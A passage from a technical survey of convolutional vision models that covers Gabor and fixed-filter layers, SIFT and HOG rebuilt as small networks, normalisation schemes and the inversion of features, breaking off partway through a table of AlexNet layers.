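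Removing the sparse code lowers accuracy by almost 16 points, while removing the learned compression lowers it by less than 2. The code helps by discarding a large part of β, which the reconstruction Dα leaves out. A classifier given Dα reaches 79.3% top-5 accuracy, 14 points more than one given the scattering features directly. Zarka and colleagues interpret the discarded part as clutter that varies within a category. When they let a second matrix vary freely during the search, top-5 accuracy rose to 83.7%, but the layers no longer computed a sparse code, so the analysis doesn't explain the extra 2.7 points.

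### First layers restricted to Gabor functions

A milder substitution fixes the mathematical form of the first-layer filters and lets training adjust their parameters. In *GaborNet*, Alekseev and Bobe restricted AlexNet's first layer to Gabor functions, starting from the standard Gabor filter bank. The restricted network reached 56.0% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 56.7% for the ordinary one. On a set of 25,000 photographs of dogs and cats, a smaller Gabor network reached 79.2% accuracy after 90 passes through the training images, compared with 72.6% for an ordinary network.

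ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs seem to be enough for a network to learn good filters without help. The restricted network's results fit this explanation, since it led by 49.7% to 47.4% after 25 passes, in the middle of training, and then lost its lead. Alekseev and Bobe suggest instead that ImageNet contains fewer Gabor-like features. This is hard to believe because AlexNet, whose first layer is the usual example of Gabor-like learning, was trained on ImageNet.

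In *Gabor Filter Incorporated CNN for Compression*, Imamura and Arizumi (2021) tested how many Gabor filters a first layer needs. They took VGG-16, whose first layer has 64 channels of 3 by 3 filters, enlarged those filters to 7 by 7 and trained the network on CIFAR-10. Then they replaced each filter with the closest Gabor function from a grid of candidates, trained the Gabor parameters, and deleted the weakest channels as long as accuracy fell by no more than 0.2 points. On average, 13.2 of the 64 channels remained. Before deletion, the Gabor network was 93.1% accurate, compared with 93.4% for the retrained original.

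Comparing 13 channels with 64 overstates the advantage of the Gabor filters, because ordinary networks also have unneeded channels. Imamura and Arizumi could delete 49% of the channels from the enlarged layer without the Gabor restriction, leaving about 33. Using 13 Gabor channels saves weights in the second layer, which has fewer inputs and so needs about 7,600 weights instead of 36,864. The first layer needs more weights because the filters are larger, with about 1,940 for 13.2 channels of 7 by 7 by 3, compared with 1,728 for the original 64.

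These experiments hold the filters to a designed family. Bianconi, Cusano and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-Based Refactoring of Hand-Designed Filters for Texture Analysis*, used designed filters only as starting weights and looked at what training changed. They tried five banks of greyscale filters:

- Gabor filters
- discrete cosine filters, which are waves without a Gaussian window
- Laws' masks, which combine short profiles for edges, spots and ripples
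- Zernike polynomials, which are patterns defined on a disc
- random weights

Bianconi and colleagues used each filter bank in turn as the first layer of a network trained to recognise 250 textures. They then moved the altered filters from the network into a designed pipeline, which computed the mean and standard deviation of each filter's output and passed them to an SVM.

The altered filters beat the originals on all seven other texture collections. The average gain ranged from 4.9 points for Zernike polynomials to 8.6 for random filters. Simple edge detectors changed slightly, and several complicated filters changed a lot. Filters that had averaged the brightness of a patch now detected a difference between centre and surround. Laws' 5 by 5 masks, which had been padded with zeros to fill the 11 by 11 grid, spread into the padding.

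Training improved on the designed filters, but the starting filters still affected accuracy. Some random filters came to resemble edge detectors, but the random bank generally remained less accurate than the designed ones after training. The whole network was more accurate than the designed pipeline with any of these banks, so much of its advantage came from the later layers.

A designer can also put a fixed Gabor bank in front of the network without changing the network itself. Morita and Okuno (2026) did this in *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs*, using 8,400 greyscale images of ten objects. They trained on images from one camera distance and tested on the other three. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four possible training distances.

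| Network | No Gabor filters | One phase | Two phases | Two phases and two scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 61.9 | 66.0 | 66.3 | 68.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 87.6 | 88.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 92.1 | 88.2 | 91.1 | 94.4 |

AlexNet, the shallowest of the three networks, improved with every version of the filter bank, but two of the three versions made ResNet-18 worse. Morita and Okuno conclude that Gabor filters help shallow networks more. They also trained a linear classifier on the output of each block of ResNet-18. With Gabor filters, the classifier's accuracy peaked at an earlier block, as one would expect if the fixed bank extracted features that the early blocks otherwise have to learn to extract.

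However, the size of the benefit depends on how it is measured. With the best filter bank, AlexNet's error rate fell by 6.7 percentage points, from 38.1% to 31.4%, while ResNet-18's fell by 2.3 points, from 7.9% to 5.6%. AlexNet had much more room to improve, and its proportional reduction was smaller, at about 18% compared with 29% for ResNet-18. The consistency of AlexNet's gains is better evidence for Morita and Okuno's conclusion than their size. The test was also narrow, since it used ten objects photographed in a darkroom.

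### Fixed filters in every layer

There is less reason to expect hand-designed edge filters to be useful in the deeper layers, which don't take pixels as input. Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024) tested this in *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-defined Filters*. They rebuilt ResNet-18 with only 16 spatial filters, all 3 by 3 edge and line detectors, and used the same 16 in every layer. In the first layer, each colour goes through all 16. In later layers, each channel goes through one fixed filter and then ReLU, and a learned 1 by 1 convolution mixes the results. The network has 1.46 million parameters, 13% of ResNet-18's 11.23 million.

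| Dataset | Training images | Fixed filters | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 2,020 | 65.6 | 57.2 |
| Flowers | 2,040 | 80.7 | 73.4 |
| Birds | 5,994 | 53.0 | 58.5 |
| Aircraft | 6,667 | 75.5 | 73.3 |
| Cars | 8,144 | 77.1 | 77.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 92.2 | 94.3 |

Fixed filters clearly outperform learned ones on the two smallest datasets and do worse on the largest, but the bird dataset doesn't fit this pattern. The experiments don't include ImageNet.

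Linse and colleagues did run the random baseline, on the flowers. Sixteen fixed random filters gave 74.0% accuracy, so the edge filters' shape added almost 7 points. The random filters still matched ResNet-18, which learned all its filters. Training the 16 filters on about 2,000 photographs made hardly any difference. Accuracy was 80.1% when they started as edge filters and 74.5% when they started random, so training did not make the random filters as good as the edge filters.

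The fixed-filter network's lead over ResNet-18 also depends on another designed part, a blur. Some of the network's shortcuts keep only every second pixel in each direction, which can erase a thin line, so Linse and colleagues blurred the input to those shortcuts. Without the blur, the network's accuracy on the flowers fell to 72.4%, slightly below ResNet-18's. Adding the same blur to ResNet-18 changed its accuracy by only about one percentage point.

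### How much the mixing can do

Random filters can work this well partly because weighted sums of them can produce other filters. For example, any filter with three weights is a weighted sum of the fixed filters (1, 1, 1), (−1, 0, 1) and (1, −2, 1). A third of the first minus a third of the last is (0, 1, 0), which copies the pixel. Nine fixed filters are enough to build every 3 by 3 filter, provided that none is a weighted sum of the others, and nine random filters almost always meet this condition.

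A layer could therefore apply nine random filters to every channel, learn only how to mix the outputs, and still compute anything that an ordinary 3 by 3 layer can. Although the filters would be fixed, the learned mixing weights would determine which spatial patterns the layer detects. According to Linse and colleagues, Gavrikov and Keuper's *Rethinking 1x1 Convolutions* (2023) found that networks can classify images well by learning mixtures of fixed random filters, and that accuracy on CIFAR-10 improves as the networks get wider. The algebra suggests that this happens because a wider layer has more random filters to mix.

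Linse and colleagues' own network is more constrained. After the first layer, each channel gets only one filter, ReLU comes before the mixing, and each of the 16 filters sums to zero, so no mixture of them can produce a plain average. Its results are therefore better evidence that learned spatial filters are often unnecessary.

Many modern networks use depthwise convolution, which gives each channel its own spatial filter, and then use a 1 by 1 layer to mix the channels. Most of the learned weights in this design are in the 1 by 1 layers. With 512 channels in and out, a depthwise 3 by 3 layer has 4,608 weights and the 1 by 1 layer after it has 262,144, so fixing the spatial filters reduces the number of learned weights by less than 2%.

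On ImageNet, the strongest evidence that mixing matters comes from the hybrid with three 1 by 1 layers. It learns no spatial filters before its fully connected layers, and the algebraic trick doesn't apply because the absolute values and averaging come before the mixing. It still reaches 57.0%, compared with 42.0% for scattering with a similar classifier. That is AlexNet's level but far below ResNet-200's 78.3%. The hybrid that reached 68.7% did learn spatial filters in its upper layers.

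Oyallon and colleagues found that the learned weights in the first of the 1 by 1 layers vary smoothly from one orientation to the next. The layer therefore adds up neighbouring orientations, and its output changes little when the image rotates slightly. When they expressed the weights as a sum of waves over orientation and set the smallest 80% of the coefficients to zero, accuracy fell by only about 2 points. A designer could have specified at least this part of the mixing, since tolerance to small rotations is a familiar goal.

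The choice of fixed filters still matters. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) proves that some scattering networks separate categories poorly, and that a network's ability to separate them depends mainly on how the non-linear step interacts with the frequencies its filters pass.

Trained networks can guide the choice of filters. Babaiee and colleagues, in *Unveiling the Unseen* (2024), found that trained depthwise filters cluster around the shapes of a Gaussian and its derivatives. The first derivative resembles the edge detector (−1, 0, 1) and the second resembles the line detector (1, −2, 1), so these shapes are similar to the filters that Linse and colleagues chose by hand. They are easier to interpret than the deep filters that Hadji and Wildes fitted, because a depthwise filter reads only one channel. Filters in the same cluster can still differ, and only replacing them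 and measuring the accuracy would show whether those differences matter.

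## SIFT and HOG written as small convolutional networks

SIFT and HOG begin with edge filters even simpler than Gabor filters. Most of their design is in the later steps, which sort the filter outputs into histograms, then group and rescale them. Almost every step makes the descriptor insensitive to some change in the image that has little to do with what the image shows.

| Step | What it makes the descriptor ignore | Network layer |
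|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A constant added to every pixel | Convolution |
| Orientation binning | Small changes in an edge's direction | A modified ReLU |
| Pooling into cells | Small shifts of an edge | Convolution that keeps one output per cell |
| Grouping into blocks | Nothing, but it decides which cells share a normalisation | Convolution |
| Normalisation | Contrast | Local response normalisation |
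| Clipping at 0.2 | Lighting changes that make a few gradients much stronger | Linear layers and ReLU |

The last column follows *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016), which extends the translation in their 2014 inversion paper. They wanted to reconstruct images from SIFT and HOG, which requires derivatives that neural-network software computes automatically. Their exact versions of SIFT and HOG give results numerically indistinguishable from those of VLFeat, an open-source computer vision library.

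The SIFT network implements dense SIFT, which describes patches on a regular grid. Lowe's original method first picks out distinctive points and rotates the patch around each one to a standard orientation, so that rotating the photograph doesn't change the descriptor. The network omits this rotation because a convolution applies the same filter at the same angle everywhere. The HOG network implements the version of HOG used in a later detector that models objects as arrangements of parts.

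### Gradients and orientation bins

The gradient at a pixel has a horizontal component, the right neighbour minus the left one, and a vertical component, the lower neighbour minus the upper one. Two 3 by 3 filters, G_x and G_y, compute these components. G_x has −1, 0, 1 in its middle row and zeros elsewhere, and G_y has the same numbers in its middle column. If the left and right neighbours are 20 and 23, and the upper and lower ones are 20 and 24, the gradient is (3, 4). Its strength is √(9 + 16) = 5 and its direction is 53.1 degrees.

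The descriptor then sorts gradients by direction into K bins. SIFT has 8 bins, centred 45 degrees apart, and this version of HOG has 18, centred 20 degrees apart. In the network, each bin has its own filter:

G_k = cos(2πk/K) G_x + sin(2πk/K) G_y

The filter's output is the projection of the gradient onto direction k, which equals the gradient's magnitude times the cosine of the angle between them. With 8 bins, the gradient (3, 4) produces outputs of 3 at 0 degrees, 4.95 at 45 degrees, 4 at 90 degrees and 0.71 at 135 degrees. The other four outputs are negative.

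An ordinary ReLU would therefore leave four bins active for a single edge. SIFT narrows this to the two nearest bins and shares the strength between them:

h_k = ‖g‖ max(0, 1 − Kδ_k/(2π))

Here ‖g‖ is the gradient's strength and δ_k is its angle from direction k, in radians. The example gradient is 8.1 degrees from the 45-degree bin, which receives 5 × (1 − 8.1/45) = 4.10. It is 36.9 degrees from the 90-degree bin, which receives the remaining 0.90.

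This version of HOG puts the gradient's whole strength into the nearest bin, so all 5 units go to the 60-degree bin. This rule is simpler, but it can change the descriptor abruptly. If an edge's gradient turns from 69 to 71 degrees, HOG moves all of its strength from the 60-degree bin to the 80-degree bin, while SIFT moves only about 4%. Lowe shared gradients between bins so that a small change in the image would produce a small change in the descriptor.

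Neither rule is a standard network operation. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore suggest an approximation to SIFT's rule that uses the projections directly:

h_k ≈ max(0, g · u_k − a‖g‖) / (1 − a), with a = cos(2π/K)

where u_k is a vector of length 1 in direction k. With 8 bins, a is 0.707, so the threshold a‖g‖ for the example is 3.54.

| Bin | Projection | After threshold and ReLU | Approximate value | Exact value |
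|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45° | 4.95 | 1.41 | 4.83 | 4.10 |
| 90° | 4.00 | 0.46 | 1.59 | 0.90 |
| 135° | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The approximation selects the right two bins but gives them a total of 6.41 instead of 5. The excess depends on the gradient's direction. It is zero when the gradient points at the centre of a bin and 48% when it points midway between two bins. Normalising the block later won't correct this, because it divides edges of every direction by the same number. For their own experiments, Mahendran and Vedaldi kept the exact rules and added the non-standard functions to the network.

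### A threshold that scales with the gradient

The approximation differs from an ordinary convolutional layer in its threshold, a‖g‖, which grows with the gradient magnitude. An ordinary layer adds the same constant before ReLU for every image. ReLU itself is standard, and dividing by 1 − a only rescales the result.

The table below shows how the edge's values in the bins at 0, 45 and 90 degrees would change with contrast if the threshold stayed at 3.54. The values are those after ReLU and before division by 1 − a.

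| Gradient | Threshold fixed at 3.54 | Threshold of 0.707 × strength |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 2) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.71, 0.23 |
| (3, 4) | 0, 1.41, 0.46 | 0, 1.41, 0.46 |
| (6, 8) | 2.46, 6.36, 4.46 | 0, 2.83, 0.93 |

With the fixed threshold, the edge disappears at half the contrast and spreads into a third bin at double the contrast. Later division can't undo this because the proportions between the bins have changed. With the scaled threshold, the proportions stay the same, so dividing by the overall strength cancels the contrast.

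Two ordinary layers can nevertheless approximate the threshold, because the sum of the positive projections is nearly proportional to the gradient's strength. For any gradient, this sum is between 2.41 and 2.61 times the strength, with an average of 2.55. In the example, the sum is 3 + 4.95 + 4 + 0.71 = 12.66, and dividing it by 2.55 gives 4.96, close to the true strength of 5. The first layer can therefore compute the eight projections and apply ReLU. The second, a 1 by 1 convolution, can subtract a fixed multiple of their sum from each one and apply ReLU again.

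### Cells and blocks

SIFT next adds up the gradients in each cell. Lowe's descriptor covers 16 by 16 sample points and divides them into 4 by 4 cells, so an edge can move by up to four samples and still contribute to the same histogram. The idea came from a 1997 model of vision by Edelman, Intrator and Poggio, in which complex cells in the visual cortex respond to a gradient of one orientation while allowing its position to vary. In their experiments with computer models of objects, allowing these shifts raised recognition accuracy after a 20-degree rotation in depth from 35% to 94%.

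As with directions, sharing a gradient between neighbouring cells prevents sudden jumps when it crosses the boundary between them. Suppose the cells are 8 pixels wide, the size that Mahendran and Vedaldi used. A gradient 2 pixels to the right of one cell's centre is 6 pixels from the next centre, so it contributes 75% of its strength to the first cell and 25% to the second. If it moves one pixel further right, the shares become 62.5% and 37.5%. The same happens vertically, so a gradient usually contributes to four cells. The network does this with a filter whose weights fall linearly from the cell's centre to zero 8 pixels away. The layer applies the filter to each orientation channel separately and keeps one output per cell.

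SIFT sums the strengths of edges in the same direction within a cell, whereas AlexNet's pooling takes the maximum. If a cell contains two such edges with strengths of 40 and 30, SIFT records 70 and max pooling records 40. SIFT's histogram therefore reflects the total amount of edge in the cell, which helps distinguish dense texture from a single line, while a max-pooled channel mostly records whether its pattern occurs at all.

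Grouping the cells into blocks needs only filters that copy. A SIFT block has 4 by 4 cells with 8 bins each, so the layer has 128 filters. Each filter takes 128 inputs and has a single non-zero weight. That weight varies between filters because SIFT gives less weight to gradients far from the centre of the patch, which misalignment affects most. VLFeat has a fast option that weights whole cells instead of individual gradients, and Mahendran and Vedaldi built those cell weights into the copying filters.

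HOG groups cells into overlapping 2 by 2 blocks. An interior cell belongs to four blocks, so it has four normalised copies, each divided by the strength of a different neighbourhood. Dalal and Triggs kept all four copies. The later version averages them, which approximates principal component analysis on natural images, according to VLFeat's *C API* documentation. It also adds four numbers, each measuring the total strength of one copy. This gives 31 numbers per cell: 18 for directions that distinguish dark-to-light from light-to-dark, 9 for directions that don't, and the 4 totals. Mahendran and Vedaldi left out the totals for simplicity.

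### Normalisation and clipping

SIFT divides all the numbers in a block by the square root of their sum of squares, which cancels contrast. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that this is a special case of the local response normalisation in AlexNet, which has the general form

y_i = v_i / (κ + αS)^β

where S is a sum of squares over a group of channels. Setting κ = 0, α = 1 and β = ½, and letting S run over the whole block, gives SIFT's rule.

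Doubling the contrast doubles every gradient, but when a camera saturates or a lamp moves around a solid object, some gradients become much stronger relative to the rest, while their directions change less. Lowe therefore capped each normalised number at 0.2, a value he chose by experiment, and normalised the result again.

In a descriptor with one value of 40, forty values of 5 and zeros elsewhere, the first division turns the 40 into 0.78 and each 5 into 0.10. Clipping then lowers the 0.78 to 0.2 and leaves the other values unchanged. The largest value was eight times as large as the other nonzero values and is now about twice as large. Its share of the sum of squares has fallen from 62% to 9%. The descriptor now depends much more on which gradient directions occur where, and less on the strength of a single edge.

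For a network this is easy, since

min(y, 0.2) = 0.2 − max(0, 0.2 − y)

which is a ReLU between two linear steps.

### What a network can express and what training finds

Mahendran and Vedaldi calculated the weights in their networks from the definitions of SIFT and HOG, without training. Their translation proves that convolutional layers can compute these descriptors with the right weights. It is only weak evidence that training would produce those weights, because convolutional networks can compute a vast range of functions.

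Writing SIFT or HOG as a convolutional network takes only a few layers, nearly all of types that AlexNet already has. In that sense, SIFT differs from an early convolutional network mostly in its weights.

However, SIFT and HOG filters are much sparser and simpler than learned ones, as Mahendran and Vedaldi note. SIFT's eight gradient filters have 24 non-zero weights in total, while AlexNet's first layer has 34,848 weights. SIFT's pooling also keeps every orientation separate, whereas an ordinary learned layer can mix all its input channels. For training to arrive at SIFT, nearly all the weights in the learned layers would have to become zero, and a classification loss has no term that pushes weights toward zero.

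Training a network that starts from the designed weights would show how much learning changes them. Bianconi and colleagues did this with first-layer filters. The test could be extended to binning, pooling and normalisation with Mahendran and Vedaldi's networks, because every step in them is differentiable.

### Complex Gabor neurons

In the trained network InceptionV1, the complex Gabor neurons in the second layer, conv2d1, closely resemble one part of HOG. This layer is a 1 by 1 convolution, so each neuron has one weight for each first-layer neuron. A complex Gabor neuron has positive weights for several Gabor filters of similar orientation, including filters that are negatives of each other.

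Of the edge detector (−1, 0, 1) and its negative, only one responds to any given edge after ReLU. Their sum is therefore 0, 40, 40, 0 both for the row 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50 and for its reverse. In symbols,

max(0, f) + max(0, −f) = |f|

so adding the pair keeps the strength of the edge and drops the direction of its contrast.

HOG's 9 unsigned bins do the same with gradients. Swapping the brightness of the two sides of an edge changes the gradient from (3, 4) to (−3, −4) and its direction from 53 to 233 degrees. The 18 signed bins cover the full circle, so these gradients fall in separate bins at 60 and 240 degrees. The unsigned bins cover half the circle, so both gradients fall in the bin at 60 degrees. In their first version of the translation, Mahendran and Vedaldi computed each unsigned bin by averaging signed ones. The complex Gabor arrangement likewise combines two rectified channels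 with opposite signs into one output using positive weights.

SIFT's eight bins are all signed, so they resemble individual first-layer Gabor filters after ReLU more than they resemble complex Gabor neurons. Whether to keep the sign depends on the object. A person may wear a dark coat in front of a pale wall or a pale coat in front of a dark one, and an unsigned bin treats the outlines alike. A pupil is more consistently darker than the rest of the eye, so the sign is useful there. The later version of HOG uses both kinds of bin because signed bins helped with some categories and unsigned bins with others.

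Complex Gabor neurons also tolerate shifts, but they do so by adding the responses of filters with different phases at the same position, whereas HOG pools one kind of filter over neighbouring positions. The Gabor filter with weights 0, −0.61, 0, 1, 0, −0.61, 0 responds to a row of stripes with 2.2, 0, −2.2, 0, repeating. ReLU keeps only the positive response, at the first of these four positions. The same filter with its signs reversed responds at the third, and adding the two gives 2.2, 0, 2.2, 0. Another pair shifted by a quarter of a cycle would fill the remaining gaps, much as the two wavelets do in the scattering transform.

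The resemblance is not entirely a coincidence. Lowe modelled SIFT's tolerance to shifts on complex cells, which complex Gabor neurons are also named after. InceptionV1, however, learned this tolerance by training on labelled photographs.

"An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" identifies these neurons from their weights, feature visualizations, and photographs that made them respond strongly. It describes its families of neurons as partly a matter of convenience, and some neurons received only a few minutes' attention. The weights are good evidence for complex Gabor neurons, because each connection is a single number and opposite filters are easy to recognise. They are poorer evidence of how closely a neuron matches a histogram bin. Measuring that would require showing the network an edge at different angles and recording how quickly the response falls. An exact SIFT bin's response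 falls linearly to zero over 45 degrees and is proportional to contrast.

### Which normalisations still cancel contrast

SIFT and HOG can also cancel shadows because they normalise each block separately. Suppose the left half of a photograph is in shadow and its gradients are half as strong as those on the right. Each block has its own divisor, so matching edges on the two sides end up with equal values, except near the shadow's border.

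AlexNet's version has the same general formula but a different effect. Krizhevsky and colleagues compared it to lateral inhibition between neurons, since large outputs compete with one another. The five competing channels are neighbours only in an arbitrary order, and the effect depends heavily on the formula's constants. If five neighbouring channels each output 10, normalisation reduces each to 5.8. Doubling the contrast raises the result to 11.1, so nearly all of the change survives. If the channels each output 100, the result is 23.2, and doubling the contrast lowers it to 19.7. The formula cancels contrast only over a narrow range between these cases. The constant κ = 2 stops the layer from amplifying faint noise in flat areas, which SIFT's plain division would amplify.

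Mahendran and Vedaldi's claim that rescaling the image has no effect on the output of networks with normalisation layers is therefore too strong for AlexNet. It holds for SIFT's formula but not for AlexNet's constants. In an earlier paper, they more carefully note that a network's first few layers are somewhat sensitive to the scale of the image because those layers' biases suit a natural range of values.

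Batch normalisation, which serves mainly to make training easier, uses the current batch's statistics only during training. Afterwards it uses stored averages, so it subtracts and divides by the same numbers for every photograph. If one photograph has twice the contrast, a channel's departures from its usual response remain about twice as large. Batch normalisation therefore doesn't cancel differences in contrast between photographs, which SIFT's normalisation was designed to do, although both methods divide by a measure of strength.

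Layer normalisation comes closer because it calculates the mean and spread separately for each image. Its original form for convolutional networks calculates them over all channels and positions together. Doubling the contrast of the whole image then doubles the spread, so the change cancels out, apart from the effect of any biases added beforehand. The shadow remains because both halves of the photograph share one divisor. Some later convolutional networks, such as ConvNeXt (2022), normalise over the channels at each position separately. This can also cancel a shadow, much as HOG does, though each divisor comes from a single position in the layer rather than a block of cells.

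*Group Normalization* (2018) is explicitly modelled on SIFT and HOG. Their channels come in groups, with a histogram in each group, and designers often normalise each group separately. The paper argues that learned channels may be related as well. For example, a first-layer filter and its mirror image should give similar distributions of outputs on natural photographs, so it makes sense to normalise them together. The method splits a layer's channels into groups and normalises each group using its own mean and spread for each image. Like SIFT, it groups channels, but it computes each group's statistics over every position in the image, so it doesn't remove the effect of a local shadow.

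| Scheme | Source of the divisor | Contrast of the whole image | A shadow over half the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT and HOG | One block of cells | Cancels | Cancels |
| AlexNet | Five channels at one position | Partly cancels | Partly cancels |
| Batch normalisation, after training | Stored averages | Remains | Remains |
| Layer or group normalisation over all positions | The current image | Cancels, apart from biases | Remains |
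| Layer normalisation at each position | All channels at that position | Cancels, apart from biases | Cancels, apart from biases |

Some networks, such as VGG16, have no normalisation layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi note that enlarging the input range of such a network increases its activations in proportion. If the biases were zero, doubling the input would double every layer's output, including the final scores, so the same category would still score highest. The biases in a real network make this only approximate, but it may help to explain why removing normalisation lowered AlexNet's top-5 accuracy by only 1.2 points. A shadow over part of an image is harder to handle, because it changes the relative strengths of the edges that a later neuron adds up. Without local normalisation, the network has to learn weights that tolerate this change.

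## What each representation keeps of the image

SIFT and HOG use binning, pooling and normalisation to discard image information that their designers considered unhelpful. Training determines what a convolutional network discards, so researchers have to find this out by experiment. Inversion, which reconstructs an image from its features alone, works on both kinds of system.

### Searching for an image with the right features

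Mahendran and Vedaldi's search starts with an image of random noise and adjusts its pixels over a few hundred steps, much as training adjusts a network's weights. The weights stay fixed during the search.

Apart from a scaling constant, the quantity they minimise is

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖²/‖Φ₀‖² + λ₁ Σ |x_i|⁶ + λ₂ Σ (h_i² + v_i²)^(β/2)

The first term measures how far the features of the current image, Φ(x), are from the target features, Φ₀. Dividing by the size of the target puts layers with large and small outputs on the same scale.

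The λ₁ term keeps pixel values within a normal range. It penalizes x_i, the difference between pixel i and the image's average, and doubling that difference makes the penalty 64 times as large.

The λ₂ term favours smooth images by penalising h_i and v_i, the changes in brightness from pixel i to its right and lower neighbours. Suppose a row of pixels rises from 10 to 50. With β = 1, the penalty is 40 whether the rise is a single jump or four steps of 10. With β = 2, the penalty is 1,600 for the jump but only 400 for the four steps. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose β = 2 because β = 1 left isolated spikes in the reconstructions, although β = 2 caused some blur.

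Many images can share the same features. For example, an edge detector followed by an absolute value responds equally strongly to a row with a single edge, the same row reversed, and a copy that is 10 units brighter throughout. A search that inverts these features could return any of the three, so repeating it from different random starts shows which differences the features ignore.

### HOG and dense SIFT

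The table gives average errors on the first 100 validation images of the 2012 ImageNet contest. HOGgles is an earlier method for inverting HOG. "Shared bins" means that HOG divides each gradient between the two nearest orientation bins, as SIFT does.

| Features | Inversion method | Error, first paper | Error, 2016 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOG | HOGgles | 66.2% | 60.1% |
| HOG | Mahendran and Vedaldi | 28.1% | 36.6% |
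| HOG with shared bins | Mahendran and Vedaldi | 10.7% | 11.6% |
| Dense SIFT | Mahendran and Vedaldi | 10.9% | 9.4% |

In the first paper, an error of 100% equals the average distance between the features of two different photographs. Mahendran and Vedaldi changed the penalties and the error formula for the 2016 version, so the two columns aren't directly comparable.

These errors are differences between features, not pixels. The original photograph would score zero, so any error comes from the search or the penalties, not from information the features lost. HOGgles' 66.2% means it returned images whose HOG features were quite different from the target's, although much better matches existed.

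HOG's binning rule probably makes the search harder. A gradient at any angle between 50 and 70 degrees goes entirely into the 60-degree bin, so turning an edge slightly usually changes nothing and gives the search no guidance about the edge's direction. Splitting a gradient between neighboring bins provides that guidance and keeps more information. In the previous section's example, SIFT put 4.10 units of a gradient in the 45-degree bin and 0.90 in the 90-degree bin. The second bin has 18% of the total, so the gradient's angle must be 45 + 0.18 × 45 = 53.1 degrees.

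HOG with shared bins and dense SIFT have similar errors, but the images reconstructed from SIFT are much more detailed, so judging what a representation keeps requires looking at the reconstructions. Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute the difference in detail to HOG's heavier normalisation.

### What people recognise in inverted HOG

Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing Object Detection Features*, describe how HOGgles works and test whether people can recognise its reconstructions. The method learns two paired dictionaries from millions of image patches. Each entry has a small picture in one dictionary, U, and the corresponding HOG pattern in the other, V. To invert a HOG descriptor φ, HOGgles finds the amounts α that minimise

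‖Vα − φ‖² + λ Σ |α_k|

It then adds up the paired pictures in the same amounts to produce the image Uα. This is sparse coding again, but it finds the amounts with one dictionary and applies them to the other.

Vondrick and colleagues showed people reconstructions of 2,000 image patches, with three people judging each patch, and asked them to choose among 20 object categories. People chose correctly 38.3% of the time with the reconstructions and 19.1% with the standard HOG diagram, which draws each cell's histogram as short lines. Guessing would give 5%. Doctoral students in computer vision scored only 23.3% with the diagrams, so unfamiliarity with HOG was not the main difficulty.

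Accuracy by category ranged from 68% for television monitors to 9% for potted plants. Bicycles were easier to recognise from the standard diagram than from HOGgles. Another method averages photographs with similar HOG features. Its images were slightly closer to the original pixels than those from HOGgles, but people named only 28.2% of its images correctly.

HOG also keeps some details that people can't see. In one photograph of a man in a dark room, the background looks almost black, but inverting the HOG features reveals a wall, a lamp post and a chair, because normalisation amplifies the faint gradients. The project's first preprint, *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection* (2012), describes this effect.

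Vondrick and colleagues used the method to study a detector's mistakes. The detector had confidently mistaken a patch of sea water for a car, and the inverted patch did look like one. Other confident false alarms gave similar results. Vondrick and colleagues conclude that HOG caused these errors, and that more data or a better learning algorithm would probably not remove them.

Vondrick and colleagues also asked participants to do the detector's job using only inverted HOG patches. Averaging 25 answers per patch, they found that participants matched the detector on cars, did slightly better on chairs and slightly worse on people. With the original photographs, participants identified chairs almost perfectly. The researchers take the gap between the results for HOG patches and photographs as a measure of what HOG discards.

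However, some of the gap comes from HOGgles. Mahendran and Vedaldi's method found images that matched the HOG features much more closely, so the HOGgles pictures left out some of what HOG contained. A learning algorithm with direct access to the features could use those details. The experiment shows that the false alarms resemble real objects in coarse structure, but it doesn't show that their features are too similar for any classifier to separate.

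### Networks that learn to invert features

In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a second network to predict a photograph from its features. Their method measures errors in pixels and takes about 5 milliseconds per image after training.

The network is trained to minimise squared pixel error, so its best prediction is the average of all the photographs that could have produced the features. If a pixel has the value 40 in half of those photographs and 200 in the other half, predicting 120 gives an average squared error of 6,400, while predicting 40 gives 12,800. When the features leave an edge's position uncertain, the average is a blurred edge, so the blur shows which details the features don't determine.

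Dosovitskiy and Brox measured reconstruction error as the pixel error divided by the average distance between test images. For HOG, their network's error was 0.24, compared with 0.61 for HOGgles and 0.63 for Mahendran and Vedaldi's method. Their network had an advantage because it was the only one of the three methods trained to minimise this error. Even so, the earlier result for HOG understated how much of the image could be recovered.

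They also inverted SIFT, with an error of 0.28, and local binary patterns, with an error of 0.38. Local binary patterns record which of a pixel's eight neighbours are brighter than it, then count these patterns within each cell. The three scores don't rank the designs fairly. The SIFT version described only selected points (about 3,000 in one photograph) rather than a dense grid. The binary patterns used 16-pixel cells with 58 numbers each, while HOG's 8-pixel cells gave 124 numbers for the same area.

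Some of what looks right in these reconstructions comes from the training photographs. Dosovitskiy and Brox computed all three designed features from grey images, but their networks often coloured grass, trees, sky and sea correctly. The networks must have identified the scenery from the features and added its usual colour. Where the colour was less predictable, as with people, the networks sometimes left the area grey.

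Brightness is a harder case because the network reconstructed dark regions as dark, although HOG uses only normalised gradients. Multiplying the input's brightness by 10 or 0.1 barely changed the reconstruction, so the network was not relying on traces of the original scale. Dosovitskiy and Brox suggest that it added up gradients across the image. For example, if brightness rises at every edge from left to right, the right side must be lighter. The network may also have recognised the scene.

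### AlexNet, layer by layer

A 227 × 227 pixel colour photograph consists of 154,587 numbers. The table shows how many numbers the layers of AlexNet output, after any pooling and normalisation, and what reconstructions from those layers look like.

| Layer | Numbers | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 69,984 | Nearly the original photograph |
| Second convolutional | 43,264 | Close to the original, with slightly less detail |
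| Third and fourth convolutional | 64,896 each | Recognisable photograph, increasingly fuzzy |
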